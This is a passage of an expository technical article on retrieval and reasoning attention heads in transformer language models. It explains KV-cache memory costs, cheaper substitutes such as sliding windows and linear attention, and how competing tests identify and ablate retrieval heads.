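# Retrieval and Reasoning Heads in Transformers, and Whether Efficient Architectures Can Preserve Them

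## Attention heads, their memory cost, and the argument for keeping only some of them

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. A mid-sized model has about a thousand of them, and researchers have found that some have recognisable functions. Retrieval heads, for instance, fetch a needed word or number from far back in the text. Other heads seem to matter more than most when a model works through a problem in steps.

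Attention also needs more memory as a text gets longer, because a head can reach any earlier token only if the model stores a record of every one. Engineers have therefore proposed keeping full attention for the few heads that need it and using something that takes less memory everywhere else.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers have no other channel between them, so the input to a component high in the stack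 depends, at least a little, on all the components below it.

Each layer has two parts, the attention heads and a feed-forward block. Only the attention heads move information between positions. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

A head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. In Llama-3.1-8B each of these has 128 numbers. One can think of the key as a label, the value as the content filed under it, and the query as the label to search for. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, give the rule for combining them. Written out for a single position $t$, with $d$ for the length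 of the keys, it is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The head scores each position up to $t$ by taking the dot product of its key with the query at position $t$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides each score by $\sqrt{d}$, because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make training difficult. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. Positions after $t$ get no weight, because a model that predicts the next token must not have access to that token.

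The exponential makes exact retrieval possible. Suppose one key scores 10 points higher than each of a thousand others. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, that key's position receives about 96% of the weight, and the head copies its value almost cleanly, however far back it is.

A single head can produce only one average per position, so every layer runs several in parallel, each with its own matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, 1,024 in all. In the original description, each layer joins its heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as letting each head add its own contribution to the residual stream separately. A researcher can therefore delete one head's term from the sum, leave the other heads in its layer unchanged, and see what the model can no longer do. Most claims about what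 a given head is for are based on this method, called ablation, or on a similar one.

### What the cache costs

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step every head needs the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Recomputing them would be wasteful, so the model stores them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. (Old queries have no further use.) The size in bytes is

$$2 \times L \times H_{kv} \times d \times b \times T$$

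for $L$ layers, $H_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, keys and values of length $d$, $b$ bytes per number and $T$ tokens. The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value.

In the original transformer, every head had its own keys and values. Most recent models instead use grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a compromise between that design and sharing one set of keys and values among all heads. Each head keeps its own query, but each group of heads shares one set of keys and values, called a KV head. Ainslie and colleagues converted T5-XXL, a large Google model, to eight KV heads by averaging the old key and value matrices within each group and training for a further 5% of the original steps. The average score across their tasks went from 47.2 to 47.1, and the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds. With a single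 KV head, the time was 0.24 seconds and the score was 46.6.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, which makes 128 numbers per head. A copy of the model's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, agrees and gives 131,072 tokens as the longest text. With 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), one token costs

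$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

and a text of the full 131,072 tokens costs 16 GiB. Without the sharing it would be 64 GiB. Sixteen is already about as much as the weights of the whole model, and each user needs a separate cache: *MosaicKV* (2026) puts the cost of eight simultaneous requests at this length at 128 GB, eight times the weights.

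Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, ran three models of about seven billion parameters on one 16 GB graphics card and found that their caches were exactly the size the formula predicts. The original LLaMA 7B, which doesn't share KV heads and so needs 512 KiB per token, ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, whose 28 query heads share 4 KV heads in each layer, stored 64,000 tokens in a 3.5 GiB cache.

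The cache takes up memory and also slows generation, because the model has to read all of it for every new token. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that on long texts most of the time goes into moving those bytes and very little into arithmetic. Serving many users at once does not help much, because the model can read the weights once for all of them but has to read each user's cache separately. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by a constant factor, but the cache still grows with text length.

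Sharing also complicates counting heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 query heads but only 256 KV heads, each serving four query heads and taking up 64 MiB at full context length. If only one of those four query heads doesn't need distant tokens, no cache is saved, because the other three still do. "Ten per cent of heads" can therefore mean quite different amounts of memory, depending on whether it refers to query heads or KV heads.

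### Two cheaper substitutes

Sliding-window attention keeps the softmax but lets each position attend only to the most recent tokens, so the cache stops growing once the window is full. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a KV head in Llama-3.1-8B would need 2 MiB instead of 64 MiB.

What lies outside the window is gone, or very nearly. In principle information can still travel further in hops, since a token inside the window has itself taken in material from its own window one layer down. By that reasoning the makers of Mistral 7B, a model with a 4,096-token window, gave its top layer a theoretical span of about 131,000 tokens. Kannekanti and colleagues tested this by hiding a five-digit number in filler text and asking for it at the end. In a series of trials with the number placed close to the edge of the window, Mistral found it in all 72 cases where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end and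 in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens back. When they switched the window off and kept the same weights, the model succeeded at every position they tried in prompts of 8,000 tokens. So the weights were capable of the retrieval, and the window alone prevented it. (The test asks for one exact string. A vaguer impression of the distant text might survive the hops.)

Models trained with full attention also predict poorly when a window cuts off the start of the text. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-2-13B only its latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. With the first four tokens of the text plus the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to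 the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to fetch. Models learn to put the unneeded weight on the opening tokens, which every later position can see. These tokens are called attention sinks, and methods that impose a window on a trained model usually keep a few of them.

Recurrent layers take the other route and give up the cache altogether. They summarise the whole past in a memory of fixed size, called the state, and update it with each token. Linear attention is the simplest version to follow, and Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, derived it directly from the softmax kind. Leaving out some normalisation, the trick is to drop the exponential and weight each value by the plain dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$. The sum then splits into the query and a part that does not involve the query at all, and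 the model can keep that part as a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

Here $k_t v_t^{\top}$ is a $d \times d$ matrix containing the product of each key entry and each value entry. The model adds this matrix to the state and then discards the key and the value. For $d = 128$, the state has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. It stays that size however long the text is.

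To see what this loses, suppose the query matches one stored key $k_j$ exactly, and all keys have length one. The readout is

$$o_t = v_j + \sum_{s \ne j} (k_j \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

The first term is the value to be retrieved. The rest is interference from everything else in memory, and it vanishes only if $k_j$ is at right angles to all the other keys. At most $d$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so with more than $d$ keys some must overlap, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explained. If 1,001 keys and values pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, the interference would typically be nearly three times as long as the value. Training can arrange keys much better than chance, but it cannot remove the limit. A softmax head faces the same overlaps and suppresses them with the exponential, which it can do only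 because it still has every key separately. As *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) points out, a sliding window keeps recent pairs exactly and drops the others entirely, whereas the recurrent state degrades gradually as more pairs are added.

Newer recurrent designs still have a fixed-size state, but they manage it more carefully. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a factor below one before each addition, so older content fades. The delta rule removes whatever the state currently returns for a key before writing the new value under it. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also have a fixed-size state and update it in much the same way.

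How much this matters depends on the text. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained four linear-attention models and one softmax model, each with about 340 million parameters, on the same web text. On most tokens, the linear models' prediction loss was within 0.04 nats of the softmax model's. Their loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher on the roughly 1.7% of tokens that complete a rare two-token sequence already seen in the same text. The gap was 0.52 to 0.85 nats for rare tokens that had first appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token.

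This deficit comes partly from the limited size of the state and partly from what the layers learn in training. In synthetic tests, the number of pairs a model could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state. But a single layer trained only on recall, with a state as large as one in these language models, recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. The same paper found that ordinary language-model training does not reliably teach a linear model to copy from its context.

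### The argument for keeping a few heads

If the substitutes do nearly as well on most tokens and fall short mainly at retrieval, and if only a few heads perform retrieval, then using full attention everywhere seems wasteful. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) apply this reasoning in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They remove the heads of a trained transformer one at a time, rank them by how much each removal lowers performance on a synthetic retrieval test, keep the top few unchanged, and train recurrent replacements for the rest. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, likewise keep full attention only for heads that they identify as critical for retrieval. Both methods produce hybrid models, which combine full attention with more efficient components.

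Keeping a full cache for only some heads could save a lot of memory. Suppose 26 of the 256 KV heads in Llama-3.1-8B kept a full cache and the other 230 used a 4,096-token window. At 131,072 tokens, the cache would shrink from 16 GiB to about 2.1 GiB. If the 230 heads were recurrent instead, each with a state of 16,384 numbers that takes up 32 KiB, the total would be about 1.6 GiB, nearly all of it for the 26 full-cache heads.

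The claim that a model modified in this way is still as good as the original depends on five separate premises, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the next.

1. A few heads carry the model's retrieval and its multi-step reasoning. If hundreds of heads each did a small share of this work, there would be no short list to protect.

2. Tests can identify these heads. Besides ablation, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on an altered input, and some simply look at where a head puts its attention weight. The heads that stand out on such a test have to be the ones the model needs on real tasks.

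3. Engineers can direct compression around them. The savings must come from the other heads, in units that the architecture allows. Under grouped-query attention, the unit for the cache is a KV head together with all the query heads that share it.

4. The chosen heads go on working when the rest of the model changes. A head that keeps its weights still computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, and the replaced components below it contribute to that stream too.

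5. The evaluations in use would reveal any loss. A converted model that matches the original on a set of benchmarks has lost nothing important only if those benchmarks include the kinds of task for which the original needed what the conversion took away.

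## Retrieval heads defined by copying

The idea that a few heads do most of a model's retrieval began with the study of a simpler pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model predicts "sat", and it can do the same when the repeated tokens are random. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that together produce this behaviour.

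One head, in a lower layer, attends from every position to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so the vector at "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. The other head, in a higher layer, compares the current token with those records. When "cat" appears again, the best match is the position of "sat", and the head raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Olsson and colleagues call this higher head an induction head, and its rule is A B … A → B. The rule works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on phrases the model has memorised.

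To find induction heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A head qualifies if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and if its output raises the probability of the token it attends to. In small models without feed-forward blocks, ablations gave strong evidence that these heads account for most of the improvement in prediction as a text gets longer, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a causal test on models somewhat larger than the small ones. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced the prediction of synthetic sequences to chance in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and to not far above chance in a model of 3 billion. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

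An induction head needs a repeated token to match. When a user asks about a long document, there may be no such token where the answer has to start, so the model must use the subject of the question to find the passage. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* that certain heads do this, and named them retrieval heads.

Retrieval heads and induction heads overlap in practice. Once a model has copied the first word or two of a passage, the word it has just written also appears earlier in the text, so an induction head could finish the copy. *HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified heads that locate the answer when given only the question, and found that in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral these heads match tokens much as induction heads do.

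### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues built their detection method on the needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts a short statement (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that can be answered only from the needle. One needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the model could not answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer had to come from the text.

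While the model writes its answer, the method records where each head puts its attention. A head copies a token at a given step if two conditions hold:

1. The token that the model writes belongs to the needle.
2. The position to which the head gives its largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copied, the retrieval score for that test is

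$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Take the needle "Marta hid the spare key under a blue flower pot", and count each word as one token, so that $|k| = 10$. Suppose the model answers by repeating the whole sentence, and one head's largest weight falls as follows:

| Token the model writes | Where the head's largest weight falls | Copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | the first token of the whole text | no |
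| hid | "hid" in the needle | yes |
| the | "the" in the haystack | no |
| spare | "spare" in the needle | yes |
| key | "key" in the needle | yes |
| under | "under" in the needle | yes |
| a | "blue" in the needle | no |
| blue | "blue" in the needle | yes |
| flower | "flower" in the needle | yes |
| pot | "pot" in the needle | yes |

The head copied seven of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.7. Its largest attention weight was on an attention sink for "Marta", on a "the" elsewhere in the text for "the", and on the wrong word in the right sentence for "a". Only the largest weight counts, so a head with 40% of its attention on the right token and 45% on a sink gets no credit for that step. The score also depends on how much of the needle the model repeats. If the model had answered "under a blue flower pot", no head could have scored more than 0.5.

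Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three sets of needles and haystacks, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 depths at each length. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score across these tests exceeded 0.1. The averages settled after a few samples, so the procedure takes little compute.

The threshold is a convention. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025), which also used 600 samples, required a score of at least 0.5. An average of 0.1 is also ambiguous, because a head can reach it by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every test, or by copying the full needle in a tenth of the tests and nothing in the rest.

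### How many heads pass, and which

The models came from four families (Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5) and ranged from 6 to 34 billion parameters, including one mixture-of-experts model. In the conference version of the paper, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that 45% to 73% of heads scored exactly zero, depending on the model. Another 25% to 52% copied occasionally, with scores up to 0.1. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, and 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5.

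Even among the heads that pass, scores drop quickly. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), which reproduces the code's documentation, lists the top ten heads for Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on long texts. Head 19 of layer 16 scored 0.94 and head 15 of layer 11 scored 0.92, but the sixth head scored 0.56 and the tenth 0.40. Under the stricter threshold of 0.5, six of this model's 1,024 heads would count as retrieval heads.

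Wu and colleagues also measured how often each head copied at least one token, to distinguish heads that copy a little all the time from those that copy a lot occasionally. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K did so in every context tested. Other heads became active only for particular phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

Further training barely changed which heads were retrieval heads. The correlation between a base model's head scores and those of the model trained from it was 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and its long-text version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral. A fine-tuned copy should therefore have much the same retrieval heads as its base model.

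Correlations between model families were below 0.1, so each family needs its own list of retrieval heads. The low correlations are only weak evidence that the families have different kinds of heads, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two models could have exactly the same kinds of heads and still show no correlation, since head 19 in one need not correspond to head 19 in the other.

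### What happens when the heads are masked

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token while the model writes it. To test whether the model depends on these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them from the highest score down and compared the effect with masking the same number of random heads not on the list. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 on the needle test with the top 20 heads masked, against 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. When about 50 of the top-scoring heads were masked, roughly 5% of all heads, the scores of all three models in this experiment fell below 50, while random masking did far less damage.

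When only the strongest retrieval heads were masked, the model often recovered part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, it began to hallucinate. In those cases, the retrieval heads were attending mostly to the attention sinks, the opening tokens of the text.

Wu and colleagues then tried more realistic tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They had GPT-4 write questions about paragraphs from news articles too recent to be in Mistral's training data. The intact model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was between 55 and 57, and it stayed in that range with 50 or 100 random heads masked. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads lowered it to 47.5, and masking the top 100 lowered it to 32.3.

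They also compared chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, with prompts that asked for only the answer. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MMLU contains four-option exam questions on many subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No masking | Top 50 retrieval heads | Top 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
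| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning relies on retrieval heads because each step has to retrieve numbers and conditions from the question or earlier steps, whereas a direct answer comes mostly from knowledge in the weights. The best evidence is from MMLU, where masking 50 retrieval heads left direct answers as accurate as before but reduced accuracy after written reasoning almost to the 25% expected from guessing. On GSM8K, the intact model got almost nothing right without reasoning, so masking couldn't show the same contrast.

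The random columns also deserve attention. Masking 100 random heads cost the model more than half of its GSM8K score, so written reasoning is fragile in general, and only the additional loss is specific to retrieval heads. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the effect of masking was small: the F1 score with chain of thought went from 11.4 to 9.3 and 9.9. The intact model was already poor at that task, so this says little either way. (Whether reasoning also needs heads that do something other than copy is a separate matter, which these experiments were not designed to settle.)

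In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair, for a total of $243. With 100 retrieval heads masked, the model set out its steps in good order but used $22 for the trousers, left out the shoes and answered $125. It also miscalculated three times $16.50, so not every error in such an answer is a retrieval failure.

### Fluent answers with the wrong content

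A model with masked retrieval heads usually still writes well. Asked about San Francisco with these heads masked, Llama-2-7B-80K recommended going to the beach. That isn't what the document said, but a reader who didn't know the document's contents would have no reason to doubt it.

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, give examples from newer models. One prompt asked for an introduction to a chemical company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, at No. 8 Wuke West Second Road. With its retrieval heads masked, the model wrote a fluent paragraph but shortened the company's name to "Chengdu" and the street to "Wuke Road". With the same number of other heads masked, it reproduced both correctly. The prompt was one sentence long, so the model needs these heads for short texts too.

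A benchmark can also fail to reveal the loss. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads halved the score on GSM8K with chain of thought, but testing only direct answers on MMLU would not have shown a problem.

When Ma and Okazaki masked too many heads, the model's output degenerated into repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the top 30 to 50 heads lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, but the model still worked. Masking more than 60 reduced accuracy to below 10%.

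### Which findings hold on newer models

Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the central experiment on Llama-2-7B and three later models, with random five-character passphrases as needles and public-domain books as haystacks. The detection test was simpler than the original, checking whether a head's largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle when the answer begins, but it used the same threshold of 0.1.

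The share of heads that passed was 4.1% in Llama-2-7B, 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, 7.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% in OLMo-2-7B. Bayram then masked them in two of the models. Masking all 87 in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 58 heads in Qwen2.5 left it at 58%. Masking the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. So the two main claims, that such heads are few and that the needle test depends on them, hold for newer models, although Qwen2.5 evidently also relies on something else.

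The study was mainly about rotary position embedding, which nearly all current open models use to represent word order. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so their dot product depends on the distance between them. It treats the 128 numbers of a key as 64 pairs and rotates pair $i$ (counting from zero) by $\theta^{-2i/128}$ radians per token, where $\theta$ is a constant called the base. With a base of 500,000, the fastest pair rotates one radian per token and completes about 650 rotations in 4,096 tokens, while the slowest rotates about a hundredth of a radian.

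Developers raise the RoPE base so that a model can handle longer texts. Bayram asked whether this prevents retrieval heads from forming and found no sign that it does. Of the four models, Llama-2, with a base of 10,000, had the fewest retrieval heads, but the models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

In a second, better-controlled experiment, Bayram zeroed the slowest-turning dimensions in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2. Zeroing 16 of each head's 128 dimensions cut accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, and zeroing 32 cut it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random dimensions left accuracy at 98%, and zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in other heads of the same layers did no harm. This makes sense if a head that retrieves over thousands of tokens has to match a query with a distant key, because distance hardly affects the slow dimensions.

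Bayram also followed OLMo-2 through 45 checkpoints of its pretraining. The model had around 100 retrieval heads until it had been trained on about two trillion tokens, and then the number rose quickly to between 300 and 449. The finished model had 87 in the main experiment, so the absolute counts are hard to interpret, and this was a single training run. The study is the work of one independent researcher, and its masking experiments used texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Bayram did not revisit the correlations between base models and their descendants, or the contrast between chain of thought and direct answers.

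Other studies suggest that retrieval heads do not always form a short, fixed list. Ma and Okazaki ran the original detection script on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. In Llama-3.1, a small group of heads stood out, and they masked 40 heads. Copying was more evenly spread across heads in the other two models, so they lowered the detection threshold to 0.05 to get a useful set (79 heads in Qwen3). They suggest that when copying is more evenly spread, the unmasked heads partly compensate for the masked ones.

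Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the two copying conditions to each generated token separately instead of averaging. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but the set changed from one token to the next, and 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Masking the heads that were copying at each step lowered performance on the needle test much more than masking the same number from the top of the fixed list. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the step-by-step masking removes exactly the heads that are attending to the right token at that moment. Still, it suggests that the model uses many heads that never make the list. If so, a method that keeps full attention only for the top 5% would take it away from some heads that the model occasionally needs.

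### What a copying test misses

The retrieval score credits a head only when the token it attends to is the token the model writes. But answering a question about a document often involves attending to one token and writing another. Suppose a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question is which character lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" and contribute "Yuki" to the answer. Because the two words differ, the head would score zero, however much the answer depended on it.

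Wu and colleagues found that the heads their copying test identifies matter for more than literal copying. With 100 of these heads masked, Mistral could no longer paraphrase a sentence it had just been given, and it garbled the names in it. But this result can't show that the test finds all the heads that retrieve.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for retrieval heads that the copying score misses. They ranked heads by how much the information each one takes from the needle raises the probability of the correct answer, whatever word the head attends to. They tested on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. In Qwen3-8B, disabling their top 50 heads lowered the test score from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 heads by copying score lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling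 random heads made little difference. A list based on copying can therefore leave out most of the heads that this kind of question depends on.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve* (2025) similarly argues that copying from synthetic texts is a poor guide to how models find information in real ones. However, the copying heads still matter on harder tasks. When Gema and colleagues repeated their comparison on MuSiQue, disabling the copying heads reduced performance more than disabling the heads they had selected themselves in three of the six models. This suggests that models use both sets of heads to answer questions that combine several facts.

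## Why different tests pick out different heads

Two tests for retrieval heads, applied to the same model, often give quite different lists. On NoLiMa, for example, Gema and colleagues found that a list of copying heads left out most of the heads that mattered. Anyone who wants to compress a model around its retrieval heads has to pick a list, so it matters why the lists differ.

The tests pick out different heads mainly because they measure different things. Some measure how a head distributes its attention weight across positions. The copying score also requires the model to output the token that the head attends to. Other tests measure how much the head's output adds to the score of the correct answer, and others check whether the model can answer without the head.

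### Four heads and one question

The earlier example pairs a sentence about Yuki and the Eiffel Tower with the question of which character lives in Paris. For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The table gives invented numbers for four heads as the model answers "Yuki".

| Head | Attention on the sentence | Token with the largest weight | Added directly to the logit of "Yuki" | Fall in that logit if the head is removed |
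| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | "Eiffel" | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10% | first token of the text | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 45% | "Yuki" | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 40% | "Eiffel" | 0 | 1.3 |

Head A attends to the right sentence, but its output doesn't affect the answer. Head B fails the copying test because its largest attention weight is on an attention sink, yet the little information it takes from the sentence raises the logit of "Yuki". Head C copies the name and adds more to the logit than any other head, but removing it has almost no effect because a backup head compensates.

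Head D adds nothing directly to the logit. It writes into the residual stream that the Eiffel Tower is the landmark to look for, and head B, in a higher layer, uses this information to find the sentence. Without D, B's contribution disappears.

### Attention from the question to the passage

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score heads purely by where they look. They call the heads that come out on top QRHeads. For a question with tokens $q$ and relevant passages with tokens $D^*$, the score of head $h$ is

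$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{i,j}$$

where $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from question token $i$ to passage token $j$. If a question has four tokens, and the head sends 10%, 20%, 20% and 70% of their attention to the relevant passage, it scores 0.3. The final score is the average over a set of questions. The method needs to know which passage is relevant, but it doesn't need an answer, and the model doesn't have to write anything.

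Zhang and colleagues also replaced the synthetic needles with more natural material, 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a chat assistant can recall earlier conversations. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads found with these questions were also in the top 32 by copying score. The top 64 lists shared 32 heads. Unrelated lists would share about one head in the top 32 and four in the top 64, so the overlap is clearly above chance, though half or more of the heads in each list differ.

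Sampling noise can't explain that much disagreement between tests. When Zhang and colleagues ran their own test on three separate samples of 128 questions, the resulting lists of the top 64 heads had 51 to 53 heads in common.

They then disabled each set of 32 heads and ran the needle test. Disabling the QRHeads made the model fail almost completely, while disabling the copying heads did much less damage, even though the copying score was designed around this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 16 QRHeads also did more damage than disabling 16 copying heads, but the gap narrowed when they disabled 32 of each. So the QRHead ranking seems better at putting the most important heads first.

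The new scoring rule and the more natural questions both helped. Zhang and colleagues used the attention of 16 heads to rank the passages of LongMemEval by relevance. In Qwen2.5-7B, recall was 70.7% with the copying heads, 79.7% with heads chosen by QRscore on the old needle texts, and 83.2% with heads chosen by QRscore on LongMemEval. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81.5%, 83.4% and 85.6%. But ranking passages by attention favours heads selected for their attention, so the needle results are better evidence that the model needs these heads.

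### What a head writes towards the answer

A head like A in the table would do well on QRscore. Gema and colleagues' method, Logit-Contribution Scoring, is meant to exclude such heads by measuring what each one writes. Position $j$ contributes $a_j W_O v_j$ to a head's output, where $a_j$ is its attention weight, $v_j$ its value and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. Apart from a final rescaling, the logit of a token $y$ is the dot product of the residual stream with a vector $u_y$ belonging to that token. So the amount that position $j$ adds to the answer's logit through this head is approximately

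$$\phi_j = u_y \cdot (a_j W_O v_j)$$

The method adds up $\phi_j$ over the needle and subtracts what an average stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text contributes. This removes heads that would favour the answer whatever they attended to. In an example from the paper, a needle of 12 tokens adds 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3 in total. Twelve average tokens from the rest of the text therefore add 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. The final score is an average over all correct answer tokens in the test set.

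Gema and colleagues tested how much of the method's success comes from measuring each head's output. They kept the comparison between needle and background but ranked heads by attention weights alone. With the top 50 heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.148 on NoLiMa under this simpler ranking and zero under the full one. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-32B were 0.346 and 0.077. But two of the six models showed little difference, and in Gemma-3-27B the simpler ranking did more damage, with 20 heads disabled, the model scored 0.118 under the simpler ranking and 0.369 under the full one. Comparing attention weights between needle and background therefore already identifies many of the important heads, and measuring the output makes the result more reliable across models.

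Removal tests may also be circular. If a method selects heads because they raise the answer's logit, removing them will lower that logit almost by definition. Gema and colleagues responded by removing the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that support the answer from outside the needle, and performance hardly changed. This control is limited because a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit, and removing such a head should not hurt performance. Better evidence for the result is that the models could still recall facts and do simple sums without the top-scoring heads, so those heads do not just support whatever answer is correct.

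The split between attending to information and writing it is just as clear for images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranks the heads of several vision-language models by how well they attend to the right image and by how much useful information they write. Only 35 to 47 of the top 100 heads on each list appear on both.

### Removing a head, or replacing its output

Researchers have to intervene on a head to establish that a model depends on it, because neither its attention nor its output can show this. In an ablation, they remove the head's contribution, though some methods are more drastic than others. Ma and Okazaki set the relevant part of the output matrix to zero, so the head writes nothing. Gema and colleagues replace the head's query with its average query, so the head still runs but its attention no longer depends on the question. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* objects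 to interventions on the query because the head can still write something.

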